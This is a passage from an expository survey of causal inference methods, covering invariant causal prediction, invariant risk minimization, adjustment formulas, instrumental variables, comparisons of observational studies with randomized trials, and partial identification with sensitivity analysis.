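Correlated candidates make the problem worse. If a true cause and another variable are nearly identical, a set containing either one may pass, and the method then reports neither. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, propose weaker guarantees that let the analyst learn more. In their simulated example, eight of the ten candidates were true causes and the permitted error rate was 20%. The original method found one cause. A version that limits the average share of false causes among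 those reported returned seven variables, five of them true causes. Another version gave 80% confidence that at least three variables in a particular group of four were causes, but did not identify which ones.

### Predicting gene deletions in yeast

The best test of invariant causal prediction against experiments uses biologists' measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Meinshausen and colleagues divided the deletions into five blocks. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and four blocks of deletions as another, then predicted which genes would respond to the deletions in the fifth block. They repeated this until every block had served as the test.

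A prediction counted as correct only if the deletion pushed the activity of both the deleted gene and the predicted target outside the range seen in the other data. About 0.1% of all possible pairs of genes met this standard. All of the method's top four predictions met it, as did seven of its top 20. Twenty random guesses would include at most 0.03 correct pairs on average.

In an earlier test on the same data with a looser standard, Peters and colleagues got six of eight predictions right. Guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and a method built on the PC algorithm got two of its top eight right. But the success rate depended on the settings. With a less strict check on how well the models fitted, nine of 21 predictions were right.

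These results are impressive for a hard problem, but narrow. The top 20 predictions included seven of the more than 10,000 strong effects in the data. The genes' names encode their positions, and in three of the top four pairs, the two genes are close together on a chromosome. Deleting a gene can physically disturb its neighbors, so some of these successes may not reflect one gene's activity influencing another's. The second environment also consisted entirely of experiments, so the method extended what biologists had learned from some deletions to others. This is useful for deciding what to test next, but it is different from learning by passive observation.

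### When an environment misleads

The 95% guarantee depends on the assumptions that the environments do not affect Y directly and that no hidden common cause links Y to its recorded causes. The data may not be enough to check these assumptions.

If an environment does act on Y, usually every set fails and the method reports nothing. But it can also report a false cause. Suppose the river gauge is almost exact, and the second environment differs because engineers have opened a dam upstream. Rainfall alone fails the test because it no longer predicts the flow in the same way, while the gauge passes because it tracks the flow whatever the source of the water. The only sets that pass are the gauge alone and the gauge with rainfall. The gauge is in both, so the method reports that it drives the river. Peters and colleagues prove that under further assumptions any false causes are at least indirect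 causes of Y, but their proof doesn't prevent this error, since a realistic sample couldn't reveal the tiny change in how the gauge relates to the river.

Real cases can be hard to judge. Peters and colleagues analyzed records of 4,739 American high-school pupils to find what causes people to complete a bachelor's degree. Their two environments were pupils who lived within about 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived farther away. Of 8,192 possible sets of characteristics, 1,565 passed, and the analysis singled out two causes, test scores and having a father without a college degree. They used only passive observation, but they assumed that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree. That is doubtful, because living near a college makes attending it cheaper. Economists often use distance to college as an instrumental variable for this reason. Ambition, which was not recorded,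 could also affect both test scores and degrees.

An analyst who suspects that a few environments act on Y can accept any set that is invariant across all the others, or can compare environments two at a time. Meinshausen and colleagues took the second approach with measurements of 11 molecules in immune cells under eight conditions, some of which involved drugs that might act directly on the molecule of interest. They found 15 arrows, of which 12 were already in the literature. The other three were the reverse of known arrows, which is plausible because cells contain feedback loops.

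A hidden common cause can produce a similar mistake. Suppose weather stations record storms and barometer readings but not air pressure. Low pressure is more common in some regions than in others, so storms are too, and the method rejects the empty set of causes. Accurate barometers predict storms equally well in every region, so the method identifies barometer readings as a cause of storms. Data from an environment where something disturbed the barometers, such as a fault in one batch, would correct the mistake.

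But comparing environments can also remove hidden confounding. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.8 is the sum of a real effect of 0.3 and a contribution of 0.5 from hidden causes. If some outside influence in a second environment adds 1 to the variance of X and changes nothing else, the covariance of X and Y rises from 0.8 to 1.1, because the extra variation in X reaches Y only through the real effect. Dividing the increase in covariance (0.3) by the increase in variance (1) gives the real effect, 0.3. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains, a 2015 method called backShift applies the same subtraction to many variables at once. It works if the shifts differ enough between environments and the confounding stays the same.

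If the shift acts on the hidden cause instead, the calculation gives a wrong answer. In the common-cause model, X has no effect on Y. If the variance of L rises from 1 to 2, the variance of X and its covariance with Y both rise by 0.8, so the estimated effect is 1. When the variables are normally distributed, the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data, because a model in which X has an effect of 1 and only X shifted fits both environments exactly. The analyst needs outside knowledge of what the change in conditions acted on.

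### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, which images don't provide. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tried to extend the idea to neural networks. They imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels using photos in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts. The network may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal, and then misclassify a cow at the beach.

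If 80% of the cows in one country's photos are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Shuffling all the photos together, as is usual, removes this clue. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping photos from different environments (here, countries) separate and training the network to compute features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

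The proposal attracted many followers but fell short of its aim. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyzed it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, the method is guaranteed to find the right features only if there are more environments than features whose relationship to the label varies, such as the background. With fewer environments, a classifier that uses only the varying features can have a lower training error than the one that ignores them. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more of these features than there are environments.

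The nonlinear case is worse because a network can satisfy the training objective almost perfectly and look invariant in every training environment, yet get nearly every prediction wrong when the correlations reverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method fundamentally does not improve on ordinary training in this setting. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems like the cow example, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

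Other work looks for invariance among recorded variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes several such methods, including Causal Dantzig, which estimates linear effects from equations that hold in every environment, and NegDRO, which looks for coefficients whose prediction error stays the same across environments. The paper's own approach treats the search for invariant predictors as an optimization problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities.

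### Learning from many small groups

An analyst with thousands of groups can learn which of two linked variables causes the other from just two records in each group. Suppose that 20% of patients are infected in half of all hospitals and 80% in the other half, and that a test gives the right result 90% of the time. If the first of two patients from the same hospital is infected, the chance that her test is positive is 90%, whether or not the second patient is infected. But if all we know about the first patient is that she tested positive, the chance that she is infected depends on the second patient's result. It is 94% if the second also tested positive and 83% if the second tested negative, because a second positive makes it more likely that the hospital has many infections.

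Therefore, if a patient's infection status is known, the infection status of another patient at the same hospital doesn't help to predict the first patient's test result. But if only the first patient's test result is known, the other patient's result does help to predict whether the first patient is infected. This asymmetry shows that infection affects the test result and not the reverse. Detecting it requires data on more than one patient per hospital and a record of which patients came from the same hospital.

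Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) developed the general theory in *Causal de Finetti*. Records within a group are exchangeable if their order carries no information. By de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter, such as a hospital's infection rate, and then drawn each record independently using that parameter. Guo and colleagues proved that if the records also show the pattern of independence that a causal graph implies across patients, each mechanism has its own hidden parameter, and these parameters are independent. This gives a statistical meaning to the idea that causes and mechanisms have separate origins, which Janzing and Schölkopf had expressed in terms of description length.

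Data of this kind identify the whole causal graph if faithfulness holds, there are no hidden common causes, and every mechanism varies. A single pooled sample would identify only the graph's Markov equivalence class. The proofs cover variables with a limited number of categories, and Guo and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for continuous variables.

The number of groups needed can be very large. In simulations with two records per group, Guo and colleagues used up to 4,000 groups to find the direction of one arrow, 10,000 for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. The parameters also have to vary independently. If hospitals with many infections had overworked laboratories that made more errors, another patient's infection would help predict a test result, and the asymmetry would no longer reliably show the direction.

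Stronger assumptions reduce the number of environments needed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two environments in addition to the original one can be enough to identify any loop-free graph, however many variables it has. The rules that compute the variables must stay the same across environments, and the shifts must follow a specified pattern. The values of each variable and its direct causes must also uniquely determine its noise term. Many yes-or-no outcomes don't meet this last condition. Whether someone finds a job, for example, may depend on many small chance events, and different combinations can lead to the same result.

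## When can an effect be calculated without an experiment, and how often is the answer right?

Analysts often know much of the causal graph already and want to know how large one effect is. If they know enough of the graph, they can sometimes calculate what an intervention would do from passive observation alone. Researchers have checked many such calculations against randomized trials, with mixed results.

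### Adjusting for a confounder

Suppose a school offers tutoring mainly to pupils who start the year behind.

| Starting level | Tutored pupils | Pass rate | Untutored pupils | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 200 | 90% | 800 | 80% |
| Behind | 800 | 50% | 200 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 58% | 1,000 | 72% |

Overall, tutored pupils pass less often by 14 percentage points. But at each starting level, they pass more often by 10 points. The back-door adjustment formula gives the effect of tutoring if starting level is the only confounder:

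P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is tutoring, y is passing and z is the starting level. The formula weights the pass rate at each level by that level's share of the whole school, which is one half. It gives a pass rate of 70% if everyone gets tutoring and 60% if nobody does. The crude comparison wrongly makes tutoring look harmful because 80% of the tutored pupils started behind, compared with 20% of the others.

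A back-door path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The formula works if the variables in z block every back-door path and X affects none of those variables. The data must also contain both treated and untreated cases at each value of z, a condition called overlap.

The numbers alone don't determine whether to adjust for pupils' level. If the school had assigned tutoring at random and measured level halfway through the year, after the tutoring itself had put pupils behind, the crude figure of −14 points would be the correct total effect.

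Adjusting for a collider can create bias where there was none. Suppose tutoring is assigned at random and has no effect, half of pupils are talented, and talented pupils pass 90% of the time compared with 50% for the rest. Tutored and untutored pupils then both pass 70% of the time. Now suppose an honors class admits everyone who is tutored or talented, and no one else. Within the class, tutored pupils still pass 70% of the time, but the untutored pupils are all talented and pass 90% of the time. An analyst who compares only honors pupils would conclude that tutoring lowers the pass rate by 20 points.

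Even a variable that the treatment doesn't affect can be a collider, as friendship was in the obesity studies, so adjusting for every recorded variable isn't safe.

### Using a mechanism in between

An effect can sometimes be calculated without an experiment even when a confounder is hidden. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether express delivery makes customers order again. Loyal customers choose express more often and would reorder more often anyway. The shop has no measure of loyalty, but it knows which parcels arrived on time.

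| Delivery | Arrived on time | Reordered if on time | Reordered if late | Reordered overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 90% | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Standard | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The front-door formula calculates the effect in two steps, with m standing for whether the parcel was on time:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum gives the effect of punctuality, using the choice of delivery (x′) to block the path through loyalty. With half of customers choosing express, 55% would reorder if every parcel were on time and 35% if every parcel were late. The outer sum weights these figures by how often each kind of delivery is on time or late, which gives 53% reordering if everyone had express delivery and 45% if everyone had standard. The effect of express delivery is therefore 8 points, compared with a crude gap of 38.

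This calculation assumes that express delivery affects reordering only through punctuality, and that no hidden variable affects both punctuality and reordering. It would fail if the extra charge annoyed customers, or if people in remote places got more late parcels and had fewer other shops to choose from. Convincing examples are rare because few mechanisms meet both conditions.

### What it means that the do-calculus is complete

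Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting formulas that contain interventions. The rules state when an analyst may drop an observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention. Each rule requires a d-separation check on a graph with certain arrows removed.

In the tutoring example, the analyst first splits the pass rate by starting level:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

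Conditioning on starting level blocks the only back-door path, so the second rule replaces P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z). Tutoring cannot affect the starting level because it comes later, so the third rule replaces P(z | do(x)) with P(z). These two replacements give the back-door formula, and a longer series of steps gives the front-door formula.

In 2006 two teams proved that the do-calculus is complete. If an effect is identifiable from a graph and the distribution of the recorded variables, the rules of the do-calculus can produce a formula for it without any interventions. Algorithms can determine whether an effect is identifiable in this way.

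Completeness does not guarantee that the graph is right. It also covers only what follows from the graph, and an assumption about the form of an effect can sometimes make it possible to identify effects that the graph alone does not.

### Instrumental variables

In the earlier job-training example, a lottery decides who is invited, but hidden motivation affects both who joins and who finds work. Suppose invitations raise participation from 10% to 60% and employment from 40% to 45%. If an invitation affects employment only by getting people into the program, the 5-point rise in employment comes from the 50% of invitees who joined because they were invited. The program therefore raised their chance of employment by 5/0.5 = 10 percentage points.

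The invitation is an instrumental variable, or instrument. In general, with Z as the instrument, the estimate is

(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

This gives the average effect on people whose treatment depends on the instrument, under four assumptions:

- The instrument changes the treatment.
- The instrument and the outcome have no hidden common cause.
- The instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.
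- The instrument doesn't push anyone away from the treatment (here, nobody joins only if they are not invited).

Data can confirm only the first of these assumptions. They can sometimes refute the others, as when the data in the earlier lottery example violated an inequality, but a dataset that passes every such test may still come from a model in which one of those assumptions is false. The do-calculus cannot derive the effect from this graph. Without the fourth assumption or something similar, the data usually give only a range of possible effects.

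Small violations matter most when the instrument is weak. If invitation letters raised participation by only 2 percentage points, and the letters also directly raised employment by 1 point, the estimate would be wrong by 1/0.02 = 50 points.

### Natural experiments

A real lottery satisfies the second assumption by design. In a natural experiment, circumstances that nobody designed set a variable almost as randomly as a lottery would. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared London houses supplied by two water companies whose pipes often ran along the same streets. One company took its water from a stretch of the Thames polluted by sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Neighbors with similar lives had different water, so it is hard to think of a confounder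 that could explain such a large difference.

Mendelian randomization uses genes as instruments. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene almost at random, before diet, income or illness can have any influence. For example, people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and doctors long suspected that HDL protects the heart. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and coauthors studied a gene variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had about 13% lower odds of a heart attack, but their odds were almost the same as non-carriers'. Trials of drugs that raise HDL have mostly been disappointing too. Variants that raise LDL cholesterol do increase the risk of a heart attack, which agrees with trials of drugs that lower LDL.

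The main threat to Mendelian randomization is that a gene may affect the outcome by a route other than the exposure being studied, which violates the third assumption. Ancestry can violate the second, because groups with different ancestors may differ both in their genes and in how they live. Genetic differences also act over a whole lifetime, so estimates based on them may overstate the effect of a few years of treatment.

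### Job training, from LaLonde to tax records

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether observational methods could reproduce an experiment's result. The National Supported Work program had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to training or to a control group. LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, then applied the standard methods of the time.

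The estimated gain in yearly earnings in the experiment was $886 for men and $851 for women. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the observational estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. The people in the surveys were very different from the trainees. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for men in the two surveys.

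In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got close to the experimental result for a subset of the men by discarding survey members who didn't resemble the trainees. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed that subset, for which the experiment gives a gain of $1,794. A crude comparison of the trainees with members of the larger survey gives a loss of $8,497, but modern methods all give positive estimates, several close to the experimental figure.

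This success was probably luck. As a placebo test, Imbens and Xu used the same methods to estimate the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before it began, when the true effect had to be zero. Every method found a large loss, so the trainees must have differed from similar-looking survey members in some way that the methods had not adjusted for. Modern methods also failed to match the experiment with LaLonde's original sample of men. By contrast, a study of Massachusetts lottery players passed its placebo tests. It had data on the players' earnings for six years before they won, which probably captured most of the relevant differences between them.

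Longer earnings histories have since made a large difference for job training too. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) compared observational estimates with 37 randomized trials of training and employment programs. It used American tax records to predict what each participant would have earned without the program. The method, double machine learning, combines a model that predicts the outcome with one that predicts who gets the treatment.

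The observational and experimental estimates had a correlation of 0.93. In the trial of one program, Year Up United, participants gained $9,627 a year, and the observational estimate from tax records was $10,116. Chetty and colleagues also applied older methods to the same 37 trials to find out where the improvement came from. The errors below are root mean squares, with the part due to chance removed.

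| Method | Variables | Comparison sample | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Similar to LaLonde's | Small | $4,485 |
| Double machine learning | Similar to LaLonde's | Very large | $3,279 |
| Linear regression | Five-year work history, industry, neighborhood and others | Very large | $2,698 |
| Double machine learning | Five-year work history, industry, neighborhood and others | Very large | $1,717 |

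Work history was the most useful information. The typical bias was $10,603 for a model with only demographic variables and $3,822 for one with only work history.

A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that no bias remained. One source of bias was that many adults enroll because they have just lost a job, which does not appear in earlier records, so the method overestimated what they would have earned that year without enrolling. The estimates for two to five years later were much better because the effect of losing a job had faded by then.

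Chetty and colleagues put the total error of observational studies, including chance, at $2,073, slightly below the $2,126 for trials. That comparison assumes that observational studies have more participants. With the same number of participants, their error was $2,257, making trials slightly more accurate. But fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 American training programs have ever been tested in a trial.

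### Facebook advertising

Double machine learning did much worse on advertising, even with far more data. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analyzed 663 randomized experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7 million users each. In each experiment, some users were eligible to see an ad and others were not. To imitate an observational study, the researchers ignored the ineligible group and compared eligible users who saw the ad with those who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including users' interests and past purchases.

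They measured an ad's effect as lift, the percentage by which it raises the rate of some action among people who see it. The table gives median lifts.

| Action | Randomized experiments | Propensity score matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

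Propensity score matching compares people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. Both methods usually improved on the crude comparison, but even the better one typically made the ads' effect on purchases look several times larger than it was. With millions of users per experiment, the errors are too large to be explained by chance.

Gordon and colleagues trace the failure to missing data. Each time a user opens a page, an auction picks the ads, based partly on predictions of who will respond. Facebook doesn't keep most of the details of these auctions, so analysts can't adjust for everything that determined who saw an ad. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

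### Drug trials and insurance records

Medical researchers increasingly use target trial emulation. They specify the trial they would like to run, including who may enter, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts. They then imitate it with existing records. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team registered each protocol in advance and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

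The estimates from insurance records had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results, and 66% of them fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. In one trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning that patients on the drug suffered heart attacks, strokes and similar events at 87% of the rate of the other patients. The insurance records gave a ratio of 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after it. But for one lung-disease treatment, the trial found a benefit (0.85) where the records indicated harm (1.13).

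The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that researchers could imitate closely using the records and 0.53 for the other 16. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Wang and Schneeweiss defined "closely" only after seeing the results, and the project had chosen trials that looked feasible to imitate.

Some of the disagreements arose because the two studies asked different questions. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, examined 29 of the pairs. The differences between trials and emulations were spread 1.9 times as widely as chance alone would produce. Three features of the trials accounted for nearly all of the excess:

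- Treatment began in a hospital, where insurance claims don't record it.
- Patients had to stop taking an existing drug when they entered the trial, so the result mixed the effect of the new drug with that of stopping the old one.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it too soon.

These explanations are plausible, but Heyard and colleagues selected the three features from ten candidates using the same 29 pairs. A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives them weaker support. It collected 106 pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close emulations. A model that included delayed effects and treatment started in hospital explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

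The average difference between emulations and trials in the review was close to zero, but that does not make any single study reliable. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found the same pattern in earlier research. Across the 29 reviews it analyzed, there was little difference on average, yet 43% of the comparisons differed by an amount it classed as extreme.

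### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known conflict between observational studies and a trial concerns hormone therapy after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that a 1998 analysis of the observational studies found a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease among women who took estrogen and progestin. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women, found a 29% higher risk (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%).

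Confounding was part of the problem, because women who chose hormones also tended to be healthier and better off. *Point*, a commentary on study design, explains that many observational studies also started with women already taking hormones. In the trials, the extra risk came mainly in the first years of use. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were therefore likely to be missing from the group of current users, which made the treatment look safer than it was.

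In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues tested this explanation on the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had suggested a benefit. They treated the records as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. In this analysis, the hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period. The first figure is uncertain (confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20), but the large apparent benefit was gone. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause.

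The Women's Health Initiative also followed women outside its trial, and *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* includes 53,054 of them. When researchers separated these women by how long they had used hormones, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial. To get this agreement, the researchers only had to compare women at the same stage of treatment, without measuring a new confounder.

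### What separates the successes from the failures

Double machine learning came close to the trial results for job training but was far off for advertising, so the choice of method can't explain the difference. Tax records contain past earnings, which predict both who enrolls in training and what they will earn later. Facebook's data lacked the auction details that decide who sees an ad. Adjustment works when the records cover the main reasons some people got the treatment and others did not. The hormone studies show that the comparison must also start at the right time, and the drug trials show that it must concern the same treatment.

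More records of the same kind don't remove bias. *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* used 44 trials in developing countries to measure the typical bias of observational studies. It calculated that even with an infinite sample, an observational study could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.3 standard deviations, and many worthwhile programs have smaller effects.

Published comparisons may also make observational methods look better than they are, because most of the researchers already knew the trial's result. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the 2026 review had a public protocol. In an earlier analysis cited by the review, 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials tended to exaggerate the benefits of treatment. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted two trials' results before they were reported, and both predictions were close (0.91 against an actual 0.98, and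 1.35 against 1.28), but the second trial was too imprecise to be much of a test.

An analyst without a trial can run placebo tests, but passing them doesn't prove that no confounder is missing. Matching an experiment's result doesn't prove it either, because errors can cancel. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) makes this point after matching an experiment on one outcome. A record of many matches is better evidence. Chetty and colleagues use their 37 trials to estimate how wrong the method is likely to be for a program that has never had a trial. The estimate assumes that people select themselves into the new program much as they did into the tested ones, so the researchers limit it to similar training programs and say that other fields would need their own trials first.

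## What can be concluded when a hidden common cause may be at work?

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden common cause usually can't calculate an exact effect, but the data still exclude some answers. Partial identification means deriving the range of answers that remain. Sensitivity analysis starts with an estimate that assumes no hidden common cause, then calculates how strong one would have to be to overturn that estimate.

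### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose half the people in a set of records took a treatment, and 60% of those who took it recovered, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The difference is 30 percentage points, but healthier people may have been more likely to choose the treatment.

The average effect is the recovery rate if everyone were treated minus the rate if nobody were. The treated half contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the first rate. Anywhere from none to all of the untreated half might have recovered with treatment, which adds between 0 and 0.50. The recovery rate with everyone treated is therefore between 0.30 and 0.80. By the same reasoning, the rate with nobody treated is between 0.15 and 0.65. The average effect is at least 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 and at most 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

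Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, credit these bounds to James Robins and Charles Manski, who derived them independently in 1989 and 1990. For any outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, the range of possible effects is exactly 1 wide. The treated and untreated groups each widen the range by their share of the population, because their outcomes under the other condition are unknown, and the two shares add up to 1. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range.

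A larger sample makes the estimated ends of the range more precise but doesn't narrow the range. Recording more characteristics doesn't narrow it either, because the range for each subgroup also has a width of 1, and the subgroup ranges average out to the original one. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the range is infinite.

The range always includes zero, because the records never rule out that each person would have had the same outcome either way. Without further assumptions, such records therefore can't show whether a treatment helps or harms on average. Weak assumptions can narrow the range considerably, as the table shows for this example.

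| Added assumption | Range for the average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| Treatment never harms anyone | 0 to 0.65 |
| Treated people would have recovered at least as often as the others, with or without treatment | −0.35 to 0.30 |
| Treated people would have recovered at most as often as the others, with or without treatment | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Both groups would have recovered equally often, as after random assignment | 0.30 |

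These assumptions concern outcomes that nobody observed, so the records can't confirm them. Some are still easy to defend. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a flu vaccine probably never gives anyone the flu. They also describe a hypothetical study in which 1,400 HIV patients chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not, and 500 patients in each group died. Without assumptions, the drug could have lowered the risk of death by as much as 70 percentage points or raised it by as much as 30. If the patients who took it were at least as sick before treatment as those who didn't, it lowered the risk by at least about 48 points. This assumption is plausible if the sickest patients were the keenest to try a new drug, but not if the healthiest had the best access to it.

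### When people don't take the assigned treatment

Random assignment gives much tighter bounds, even if some people ignore their assignment. Richardson and colleagues report data from a trial that randomly assigned 337 people to a placebo or to cholestyramine, a drug meant to lower cholesterol. A participant counted as responding if their cholesterol fell by at least 28 units.

Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, and 8.1% responded. Because assignment was random, about 8.1% of all participants would have responded without the drug. In the group assigned the drug, 47.3% took it and responded, 13.9% took it and didn't respond, and 38.8% didn't take it. If everyone had taken the drug, the response rate would have been at least 47.3% and at most 47.3% + 38.8% = 86.1%. The drug therefore raises the response rate by between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points.

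This range excludes zero, but it does not account for chance. With 337 participants, each end is uncertain by several points. The range also depends on the assumption that assignment affected cholesterol only through taking the drug, which is reasonable given the placebo.

Less detailed records would still have been informative. *Causal Bounds and Instruments* (2012) calculates the range for an analyst who knows how many people in each group took the drug and how many responded, but not whether the people who took it were the ones who responded. The range is then only slightly wider, at 38.4 to 85.3 points.

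The instrumental-variable formula gives an effect of 76 points, but only for people who take the drug when assigned it. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, recommends reporting such an estimate along with the bounds. Two datasets can give the same bounds for the whole population even though only one contains clear evidence that the treatment helps some people.

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) gave a general method for finding the tightest possible bounds in such trials. A person can react to assignment in four ways: always take the drug, never take it, follow the assignment, or do the opposite. A person can also respond to the drug in four ways: recover with or without it, recover in neither case, recover only with it, or recover only without it. Together these make 16 types of people, whose shares of the population are unknown.

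Each number in the trial's records is a sum of some of these shares. For example, the share of people assigned the drug who skip it and don't recover is the sum of the shares of four types. The average effect is the share who recover only with the drug minus the share who recover only without it. A computer can therefore find the smallest and largest average effects among all mixtures of the 16 types that reproduce the records. Because these quantities only add and subtract shares, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

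The bounds can show that an effect runs opposite to the correlation. In an example that Balke and Pearl invented, a company mails samples of an antacid to randomly chosen households. Half of the people who take the antacid develop ulcers, compared with 26% of those who don't. Yet the bounds show that the antacid lowers the average risk of ulcers by 15 to 23 percentage points.

Only 31% of people who received a sample took the antacid, compared with 64% of everyone else. Among recipients, 81% developed ulcers, compared with 36% of everyone else. The sample could affect ulcers only by changing who took the antacid. Just 14% of recipients took it and developed an ulcer, so most of the 45-point rise in ulcers must come from people who went without the antacid because of the sample.

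### Automated bounds

Researchers used to derive bounds separately for each kind of study. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) presents autobounds, a program that computes bounds for almost any causal question about variables with a limited number of categories. The user supplies a causal graph, the available data, any further assumptions and the effect of interest. One of the paper's examples concerns racial bias in traffic stops, where police record a driver's race only if they stop the car.

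Many of these problems are harder than Balke and Pearl's. If a graph contains several independent hidden causes, some of the unknown shares may be products of other unknowns, which can make the problem nonlinear. An ordinary search program may then stop before it finds the most extreme mixtures, and so give too narrow a range.

autobounds avoids this mistake by also working from the outside. It divides the possible mixtures into regions and calculates limits that the effect can't exceed in each. It discards regions that can't contain an extreme value, subdivides the others and repeats. A user who stops it early gets a range that is too wide but still valid, along with a figure for how loose it might be.

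The main limitation is computing time. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes that the time such methods need can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and that they may not converge in complex cases. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, therefore identified when a single linear program is enough. His test covers graphs in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes.

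*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) requires the analyst to supply only an order in which the variables could affect one another, not a full graph. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats the result of each possible experiment as an extra constraint on the range of possible effects, which helps researchers choose what to test.

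### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

The widest bounds allow for confounders of any strength, including some that few experts would find plausible. Sensitivity analysis quantifies a confounder's strength.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version suits studies that pair each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded characteristics. If nothing hidden affects who gets treated, both members of a pair were equally likely to be the treated one. Gamma (Γ) is the largest factor by which a hidden cause could raise one member's odds of treatment above the other's. With Γ = 2, the chance that a given member was the treated one is between 1/3 and 2/3.

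Suppose that exactly one person recovered in each of 100 pairs, and in 65 of them it was the treated person. With Γ = 1, meaning no hidden confounding, a useless treatment would do this well about 0.2% of the time. In the worst case, this rises to about 4% with Γ = 1.25 and 18% with Γ = 1.5. The result stops being statistically significant at the 5% level when Γ is about 1.3. A hidden cause that raised some people's odds of treatment by 30% could explain the result, but only if it also almost completely determined who recovered.

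A limit on how strongly hidden causes act can also narrow bounds. In one of Bellot's examples, a random offer encourages people to enroll in a program. Without such a limit, between 28% and 62% of people would have the outcome if everyone enrolled. If hidden causes change the odds of enrolling by at most a factor of three from the observed odds, the range shrinks to about 33% to 49%.

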